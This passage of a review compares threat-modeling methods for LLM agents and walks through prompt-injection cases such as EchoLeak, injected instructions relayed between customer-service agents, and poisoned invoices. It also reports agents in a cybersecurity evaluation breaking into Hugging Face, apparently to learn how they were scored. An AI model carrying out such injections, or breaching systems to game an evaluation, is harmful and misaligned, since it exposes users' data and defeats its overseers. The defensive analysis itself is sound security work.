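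The drop from 80 to 15 percent is good evidence that the defenses worked on this chatbot, but it doesn't measure threat coverage, because the researchers chose the attacks and nobody counted the threats that the framework missed. They write that the framework "correctly predicted indirect prompt injection as a critical risk", but that attack was already well known, and the framework's checklist includes the OWASP list, where prompt injection ranks first. A team that had read only the OWASP list could have added the same markers and seen the same drop. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they tested a single chatbot in a sandbox.

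### A seventh category or seven layers

*ASTRIDE* keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds an "A" for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, corrupting the context an agent works from, subverting its reasoning and making it use tools unsafely. The practical argument for the new category is that it reminds analysts to consider attacks on agents, which the heading "tampering" does not, and they don't have to argue about whether prompt injection is a form of spoofing.

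But unlike the other letters, "A" names the kind of system where something goes wrong rather than what goes wrong. Stealing the budget file is still information disclosure, so the overlap remains. The new category may also be too broad to guide a search. If the STRIDE-per-element chart had an "A" only for processes that contain a model, the mail assistant would have 35 cells instead of 34. Every agent-specific attack would share that one extra cell, and one vague entry about prompt injection would be enough to fill it.

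ASTRIDE tested a whole system instead of the category. It fine-tuned three models that read diagrams on about 1,200 synthetic records and used OpenAI's gpt-oss to combine their findings. It reports the training and validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the expected text. The validation loss was sometimes as much as three times the training loss, a sign that the model was partly memorizing its training examples.

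In the outputs they show, one model found only a prompt injection before fine-tuning, but also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use afterwards. This is encouraging, but they report no precision or threat coverage for the roughly 200 records they set aside for testing. They also didn't fine-tune a version on the same diagrams without the "A", so the improvement could come entirely from the training rather than the "A". The model already knew about prompt injection, since it found one before fine-tuning.

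Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, goes further and organizes the search by layers. The framework, called MAESTRO and published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has seven:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents deal with users and with each other

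Huang considers STRIDE a useful starting point but says its scope does not cover data poisoning, attacks on learning or the behavior of autonomous agents. This view conflicts with that of the researchers who classify poisoning as tampering. They are right that the category can include poisoning, but Huang's criticism does apply to the search for threats, because an analyst who thinks about tampering with the elements of the mail assistant's diagram will not get to the training data.

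Layers help most with such omissions. The diagram also shows no monitoring system, and the fifth layer would remind an analyst to consider whether an attacker could read private mail in that system's logs. But many of Huang's threats within the layers are familiar from STRIDE, including denial of service, repudiation and impersonation. Analysts could therefore use MAESTRO as a better guide to where to look, and STRIDE's categories as a guide to what to look for. A drawback of dividing a system into layers is that an injection can pass through several of them, and an analyst who finishes one layer before starting the next may record only parts of the attack.

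### A chain of permitted steps

Christian Schneider, a security consultant, considers those pieces the main problem. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) uses the example of EchoLeak, a critical vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that became public in 2025. An attacker sent a user an email containing hidden instructions, and the user didn't have to open it. When the user later asked Copilot about recent mail, Copilot read the instructions and sent internal data to the attacker's server.

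Schneider imagines a STRIDE review of such an assistant, one component at a time:

- **Incoming email:** access to the mailbox requires a login, and standard checks partly validate the sender.
- **Document retrieval:** a filter screens the text, and the system does not directly trust it.
- **Language model:** only authorized people can change its instructions, and it assigns no permissions.
- **Tools:** the assistant can use only approved tools and has to pass permission checks.

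Schneider writes that "if you STRIDE each component, an EchoLeak-style attack looks compliant." The attack works because the assistant is allowed to take each step.

The example is weaker evidence against STRIDE than it seems. The second check passes only because the reviewer believed that the system did not trust retrieved text. In EchoLeak, the system did trust it, so the reviewer asked the right question but answered it incorrectly. An analyst who also asked whether private data could leave through the outgoing flow would find that it could. The review in the article is also hypothetical. Schneider's talk *Vier grüne Häkchen, trotzdem gehackt* ("four green check marks, hacked anyway", 2026) says that every component had in fact passed a security review, but the summary of the talk doesn't say who did those reviews or whether they used STRIDE.

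Even so, Schneider identifies a real difference between the methods. An analyst filling in a STRIDE cell looks for something wrong at that element, whereas in an attack tree only the goal at the root has to be bad. The mail assistant's tree can therefore record the injection attack even though that branch consists of routine actions, such as opening a file.

Schneider's method therefore begins with scenarios. The analyst traces an attack through five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents) and turns the most dangerous paths into attack trees. In one example, a customer's message to a customer-service system contains hidden instructions. The agent that sorts requests passes the instructions to an agent that looks up information, which passes them to an agent that changes accounts. The last agent makes an unauthorized change because it trusts the other agents.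 No single agent behaves oddly, so someone would have to compare the whole sequence with what the customer asked for to detect the attack.

Another of Schneider's checks needs no tree. It uses Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The mail assistant has all three. An analyst could remove one, for example by preventing the assistant from mailing anyone outside the company once it has read outside mail in that session. That would block the theft by email however the attacker worded the message. The check is quick and finds this kind of attack reliably, but it covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete the inbox would need neither private data nor external communication.

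Attack trees also have gaps. A basic tree records which steps an attack needs but not their order or timing, which matters if an attacker plants a false memory that affects the agent weeks later. Someone also has to think of the attacker's goal. Schneider considers this the hard part and recommends writing each goal as a short story that names an unwanted user, what they want and the damage it would do. For the mail assistant, an outsider might want it to treat a message as an order and send them the budget file.

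Schneider presents the method as an addition to STRIDE. Keeping STRIDE's categories seems right for the mail assistant, because a tree for file theft would not prompt anyone to consider missing logs.

### Harm without an attacker

Schneider writes that a story with no plausible villain is "usually not a threat, just a worry". That rule keeps security meetings short, but it excludes some of the most common ways an AI system can do harm. If the mail assistant's summary lists a Thursday deadline as Friday, the user may miss the deadline even though no one attacked the system.

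Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026) includes such failures in threat modeling. They include confidently wrong answers, overreliance (accepting wrong or incomplete output, often because the design makes errors hard to spot) and using a system for something it was not built to do. The guidance recommends starting with assets, as Mauri and Damiani do, and counts users' safety and their trust in the system among them. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) also proposes starting with assets, mainly because agents can now run code and act in other systems without supervision.

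An analyst can assign these failures to STRIDE categories, but they fit poorly. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* classifies overreliance as tampering, although nobody has altered anything when a user believes a wrong summary. The label would also lead analysts to the wrong defense, since integrity checks don't help a user who trusts the assistant too much. Mauri and Damiani's definition of availability, which requires a model to give useful outputs, fits better, but a wrong deadline in fluent prose does not look like random noise. MAESTRO also mentions overreliance, as a result of inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do.

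Microsoft also advises against ranking these risks by multiplying likelihood and impact, the method Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use. Even an error that occurs once in a million interactions would happen 2,000 times a day in a service with 2 billion daily interactions. Microsoft recommends using impact to set priorities and likelihood to choose the response, such as automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones.

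A model can also pursue its task by means that nobody approved. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. STRIDE categories such as elevation of privilege cover the break-in, but the attacker is not where an analyst expects one. A data flow diagram shows the agent as a process inside the trust boundary, and analysts usually consider what outsiders might do to it.

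Schneider treats every agent as a possible adversary. The analyst lists what the agent can reach and which permissions it has, then considers both what it could do if someone hijacked it and what it could do if it went wrong by itself. An attack tree works for both cases, because its root can be an agent's goal as easily as a person's. The wrong deadline is harder to fit into this scheme, because no one was trying to cause it.

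### Looking for unsafe actions instead of attackers

Safety engineers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at MIT, to analyze accidents that nobody intended. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), the analyst first defines the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a model showing who or what controls the system, what actions each controller can take, and what feedback it receives. The analyst next looks for ways each action could be unsafe, and finally for scenarios that could cause those unsafe actions.

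An action can be unsafe in four ways. Here they are for one of the mail assistant's actions, sending a message.

| Type of unsafe action | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | An urgent reply that the user ordered never goes out |
| Taken when it causes harm | A private file goes to an outsider |
| Taken too early, too late or in the wrong order | A draft goes out before the user has approved it |
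| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The assistant keeps forwarding mail after the user has returned from vacation |

No attacker appears in any of the rows. Prompt injection is one possible cause of what the second row describes, along with a mistaken address or a misunderstood request. The analyst doesn't have to classify the injection as spoofing or tampering, and a defense such as asking the user to approve attachments could work against all three causes.

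*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published scenario about keeping an advanced AI system under control. Mylius found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and recommends it as a complement to existing safety measures. This finding comes from one scenario and concerns structure in general, so it doesn't show that STPA would find more than STRIDE.

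*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a language-model tool for safety analysis, which is similar to the tools that write threat models. The controllers included the model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call. The hazards included unlogged model calls, rules that change between runs, and reports emailed with unresolved errors. These can all occur without an attacker, but the paper also lists a hazard in which someone alters the system description to steer the analysis. A threat-modeling tool that reads project documents has the same weakness, because an attacker could plant instructions in a document telling the model to omit a threat.

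STPA takes a lot of work, which is one reason people are building language-model tools for it. It also suits some attacks badly. In model extraction, answering each query is normal and safe, and the harm comes only from thousands of answers combined. STRIDE's "information disclosure" category points to that threat more directly. For a leaked file, though, a team could use the second row of the table as the root of an attack tree, with the injection and the mistaken address as separate branches. The arithmetic for OR branches is the same whether or not anyone intended the leak.

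## Case studies and coverage audits on AI systems

Most arguments about what STRIDE and attack trees can express use small examples, such as a single chatbot or an imagined security review. In 2026, several groups applied structured methods to larger AI systems, real or realistic, and others used a taxonomy to look for gaps in existing security tests. None of these studies had other analysts examine the same system without a structured method.

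### Three methods on one company's system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares three threat-modeling methods on a local company's software. The software reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and uses language models on Microsoft's cloud to write those customers market reports. Like the mail assistant, it takes in text from outsiders and sends text back out. Its data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities, which would give 166 cells under STRIDE-per-element. The researchers examined only the four processes they counted as AI-assisted and the flows in and out of them.

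They searched the literature in June 2025 and kept eight of the 337 papers they found. The eight covered STRIDE-AI but not ASTRIDE or MAESTRO. From these they chose three methods, all published in 2024, that target generative AI:

- **The AI-as-a-Service framework** lists STRIDE threats for four groups of assets: data, model, environment and process.
- **ADMIn** goes through known attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
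- **ThreatFinderAI** is a software tool that adds AI assets, such as prompts and pretrained models, to a data flow diagram and builds attack graphs from it. It draws on MITRE ATLAS and on the OWASP AI Exchange, another OWASP collection of threats to AI.

The researchers then checked which risks in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications each method had identified.

| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service framework (STRIDE) | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
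|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | no | yes | yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | yes | yes | yes |
| Supply chain | no | no | no |
| Data and model poisoning | yes | yes | yes |
| Improper output handling | no | no | no |
| Excessive agency | no | no | no |
| System prompt leakage | no | no | no |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Misinformation | no | no | no |
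| Unbounded consumption | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The methods did best on attacks that reach the model through its inputs or its data. All three missed the same five risks, including excessive agency, leaks of the application's hidden instructions, and improper output handling, in which other software uses a model's output without checking it. A "yes" requires only one matching threat, so these totals measure how many categories each method covered.

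The STRIDE-based framework was the only one to miss prompt injection, but this may be because it uses a different term. It lists "evasion", in which an attacker manipulates inputs to change how the model behaves, which fits a malicious email fairly well. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did the matching themselves and left a category blank when the match was unclear.

The shared gaps probably have more to do with what analysts look at when they follow the methods. None of the three has a catalog or diagram notation that includes items such as third-party AI libraries, so analysts have little reason to consider the supply chain. Misinformation and excessive agency can do harm without an attacker, so analysts can easily overlook them when using methods built around attacks.

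Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and rated the methods. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores on all seven questions, and one developer wrote that the team on its own would not have noticed data leaking through cloud services. This comment is the closest the study comes to a comparison with unaided analysis, but people often misjudge what they would have missed once they have seen the answer. If the seven had listed threats themselves before reading the report, the study would have had a baseline with very little extra work.

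### Attack trees for a personal agent

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and remember past conversations. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a realistic but invented deployment in which a solo developer runs a booking website and lets the agent answer customers' emails and query the live database.

The method has four steps. The analyst draws a data flow diagram and lists the assets, then asks the system's owner how bad a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would be for each one. For the outcomes that matter most, the analyst builds attack trees using catalogs from OWASP, MITRE and others. Finally, the analyst rates how likely each outcome is and combines that with its impact. For OpenClaw, this yielded a list of seven assets and nine harmful outcomes, eight of them with high impact.

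The likelihoods are expert judgments on a scale of low, moderate and high. For an attack, the analyst compares the attacker's skill with the skill required, then estimates the chance that the attacker gets past existing controls. For an accident, the analyst estimates how likely the model is to make the mistake. The table shows the three outcomes the paper discusses in detail.

| Outcome | Controls | Likelihood | Risk score |
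|---|---|---|---|
| A customer steals other customers' data | None | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox, approved email recipients, filtered replies | Low | 3 |
| A competitor overloads the database | None | High | 9 |
| | Limits on database queries | Low | 3 |
| The agent corrupts booking records by mistake | None | Moderate | 6 |
| | Read-only database access | Low | 3 |

An outcome with high impact can only score 3, 6 or 9, so a drop from 9 to 3 means that the analysts changed its likelihood from high to low, not that anyone measured a threefold reduction in risk. Van hamme and colleagues report no test attacks on a running agent and acknowledge that the likelihoods rest on expert judgment.

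The finding about the sandbox depends much less on the ratings, because anyone can check it against the software's design. The sandbox cuts off network access for the commands the agent runs, but the agent's messaging tool runs outside it, so stolen data can still leave by email or in a chat reply. The tree helps here because it lists the ways data can leave side by side, so an analyst can see which ones a control leaves open.

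The same analysis shows that a tree can easily miss a branch. According to the paper, the agent's browser runs outside the sandbox too. Neither of the two extra controls restricts the browser, so the final score of 3 for data theft may be too low.

The third outcome can happen without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent leaves out the word "unpaid" and cancels all the old ones. Read-only access would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't cancel any bookings, and the risk score doesn't account for that loss of function. The paper also suggests having a person confirm each change to the database, which would still let the agent cancel bookings.

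Van hamme and colleagues combine the ratings by taking the highest likelihood among alternative routes and the lowest among objectives that must all succeed. In the mail assistant's tree, this rule gives the injection branch the likelihood of its hardest step, 0.3, and the root also gets 0.3. The rules of probability gave 0.12 for the branch and about 0.16 for the root. The simpler rule can also hide the benefit of a defense. Suppose a mail filter catches half of the malicious messages, which lowers the likelihood of the branch's first step from 0.8 to 0.4. The probability of the injection succeeding falls from 0.12 to 0.06, but the branch's rating stays at 0.3 because that is still its lowest value. To compensate, analysts using the method also look at all feasible routes together instead of only the easiest.

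### Borrowed scores for a healthcare assistant

A team that wants less subjective likelihoods could take them from records of real vulnerabilities. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) tried this in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* on a representative design for an assistant that retrieves health records and answers questions from patients and clinicians. In earlier work, they had applied STRIDE-per-element to the design and combined the results with MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP list and conventional threats. They then built attack–defense trees, which attach defenses to the steps of an attack, for three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to them.

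For each step, they looked for a similar vulnerability in a public database and borrowed its ratings under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the security industry's standard scale. CVSS calculates how easy a vulnerability is to exploit as

*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*.

The four factors reflect how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user must do something. *E* is highest, at 3.89, when an attacker can carry out a simple attack remotely, with no account and no help from a user. Nagaraja and Bahsi combine the steps by taking highest and lowest values, much as in MATRA, and add the impact of the attacker's goal to get a score out of 10.

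The scores barely rank the threats, since 13 of the 15 main branches across the three trees score exactly 7.5. Impact contributes 3.60 to every branch's score, and these 13 also have the maximum exploitability of 3.89. The total of 7.49 is rounded up to 7.5. The method takes the easiest alternative at each point, so a branch reaches maximum exploitability if it has one easy way in and one easy attack. The researchers attribute the ties to their assumptions about attackers and impact, and say the scores are mainly useful for comparing defenses.

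| Defenses against prompt injection | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| Protect users' devices | 6.5 |
| Protect all five routes to the prompt | 5.3 |
| Add checks on the prompts themselves | 5.9 |
| Protect all five routes and require human approval for serious actions | 5.3 |

These figures still involve a lot of judgment, though they look more objective than MATRA's ratings. Someone has to decide which known vulnerability resembles each step, and some steps have no close match. The researchers derived their own score for one attack that had no official one. They also had to decide how each defense changes the four factors. For example, they model stronger login checks as raising the privileges an attacker needs from low to high.

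A more serious problem is that the prompt-injection branch requires an attacker to gain control of the prompt in one of five ways, such as hijacking a user's account or being a malicious user, before injecting instructions directly or indirectly. An indirect injection may need none of the five. Someone without a user's account can plant instructions in an outside source that the assistant consults, just as an outsider can email the mail assistant without logging in. If that route is open, blocking the other five leaves the score at 7.5 instead of lowering it to 5.3. A team relying on the table could spend its money on securing logins and leave the indirect attack as easy as before.

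Measured success rates, like those that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz obtained for their chatbot, could replace many of the estimates in these trees.

### Looking for gaps in benchmarks

A taxonomy can also show which attacks security tests should cover. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract attacks on language models from 932 papers. Their taxonomy excludes attacks on training and contains 507 attack types. Of these, 401 came from the papers, and the researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about threats.

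They arranged the attacks in a grid with four rows and six columns. Each row is an attacker's aim, tied to a STRIDE category, and each column is a kind of defense that an attack gets around. They then checked six public benchmarks to see which of the 24 cells they test.

| Attacker's aim | STRIDE category | Attack types | Cells tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | Tampering | 377 | 4 of 6 |
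| Hijacking the system and its tools | Elevation of privilege | 68 | 1 of 6 |
| Extracting information | Information disclosure | 35 | 1 of 6 |
| Disrupting the service | Denial of service | 27 | 0 of 6 |

None of the benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service or attacks on a model's internals. The benchmarks mostly check what a model outputs or does, but some published attacks make a model use up to 46 times as many tokens while its answers stay correct. A benchmark that doesn't record tokens, time or cost can't detect these attacks. STRIDE helps identify the gap in service disruption because it has a separate category for denial of service, while research on language models has concentrated on harmful output. Someone could also have noticed this gap from the OWASP list, which includes unbounded consumption.

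The overall coverage figure is less solid because it depends on whether one counts cells or attack types. The benchmarks test 6 of the 24 cells (25 percent), but those cells contain about 80 percent of the attack types. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25 percent figure because counting attack types gives more weight to attacks that researchers have studied more. That is a fair objection, but counting cells assumes that every cell matters equally, which nobody has shown.

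An empty cell may also reflect how the researchers sorted the attacks. Their taxonomy has no attack type in the cell for extracting information by indirect injection, even though two of the benchmarks test this and it is the main threat to the mail assistant. The researchers probably put such attacks under hijacking, where their rules place any attack that makes a model take an action. When they had Claude Opus 4.6 reclassify 200 of the attacks, about one in five ended up in a different cell.

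The audit also can't find gaps in categories that it leaves out. Iyer and colleagues dropped spoofing and repudiation as irrelevant to attacks on a deployed model, but Moia and colleagues used both in their analysis of agents, including repudiation for missing logs. If no benchmark tests whether an agent's logs can establish who ordered an action, the audit's grid has no cell for that gap.

### New tests from nine properties

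In that grid, indirect injection that hijacks an agent counts as a tested cell. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) divides indirect injection much more finely. It describes each attack by nine binary properties, such as whether the system trusts the source, whether the user can see the injected text and whether the attack changes what the agent remembers. Some of these properties depend on the user's request as well as the injected text. For example, a sentence in a document that asks the agent to send a report somewhere is an attack if the user wanted only a summary, but a legitimate instruction if the user asked the agent to do what the document says.

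Nine properties with two values each give 36 pairs of properties and 144 pairs of values. Nine benchmarks together leave 19 of the 144 untested. Fifteen of those 19 are among the 36 pairs that combine two less common values. Large benchmarks can still lack variety. One of the nine has more than 208,000 attack samples, all from four scenarios.

Chang and colleagues then used the taxonomy to write new tests. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo, one of the nine benchmarks, and had GPT-5.6-Terra rewrite each one so that the attack depended on a condition, concerned the same subject as the user's request, and changed only the content of the agent's work without adding an action. An invoice that gets the mail assistant to report a lower total than the one shown has the last two properties. The assistant only writes the summary the user wanted, so a control on outgoing mail wouldn't help.

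None of the 40 original attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna, but 7 of the 40 rewritten ones did (17.5 percent). If the two sets were equally effective, all seven differences would favor the same set less than 2 percent of the time, so this result is unlikely to be chance. When one of four defenses was added, between 1 and 8 attacks succeeded, depending on the defense. With the defense that allowed only one, the agent completed just 27.5 percent of the users' tasks.

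The experiment is good evidence that a perfect score on those 40 original cases gave a false sense of security. It is weaker evidence for the taxonomy, because the experiment had no comparison set of attacks rewritten without it. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained newer models to resist attacks like those in it, so any fresh rewrite might have worked better than the originals. The researchers also chose the three properties because they fitted AgentDojo's existing setup, so the result doesn't show that the 19 untested pairs are especially dangerous.

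### Grading one taxonomy by another

Several of these studies are partly circular. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used the OWASP list as the answer key, so the score measures how closely a method's categories resemble OWASP's. An analyst who copied out the list without using any of the three methods would have scored 9 out of 9, possibly without learning anything about the company's software.

The method and the answer key can also share sources. ThreatFinderAI draws on another OWASP collection, which should give it an advantage when the key comes from OWASP, though it still missed five of the nine risks. The healthcare trees include prompt injection, but this is weak evidence for STRIDE because the researchers started from a taxonomy that included the OWASP list.

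Gaps in coverage can be more informative than matches. When three methods all omit the supply chain, a team using any of them has good reason to check it separately, regardless of the OWASP list's merits. Likewise, the lack of tests for service disruption is worth knowing about even if STRIDE classifies attacks poorly. But a difference in labels can look like a gap, as the "evasion" entry and the empty cell for information theft show.

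Researchers can avoid much of the circularity by scoring something that no taxonomy defines, such as whether an attack works. Chang and colleagues did this when they ran their new cases. To test whether the nine properties helped, they would need to have the same model rewrite the same 40 cases after simply being asked for different attacks, then compare how many of these and the guided versions succeed. The extra work would be modest, since the model produced 35 of the 40 guided versions on its first attempt and the rest within three.
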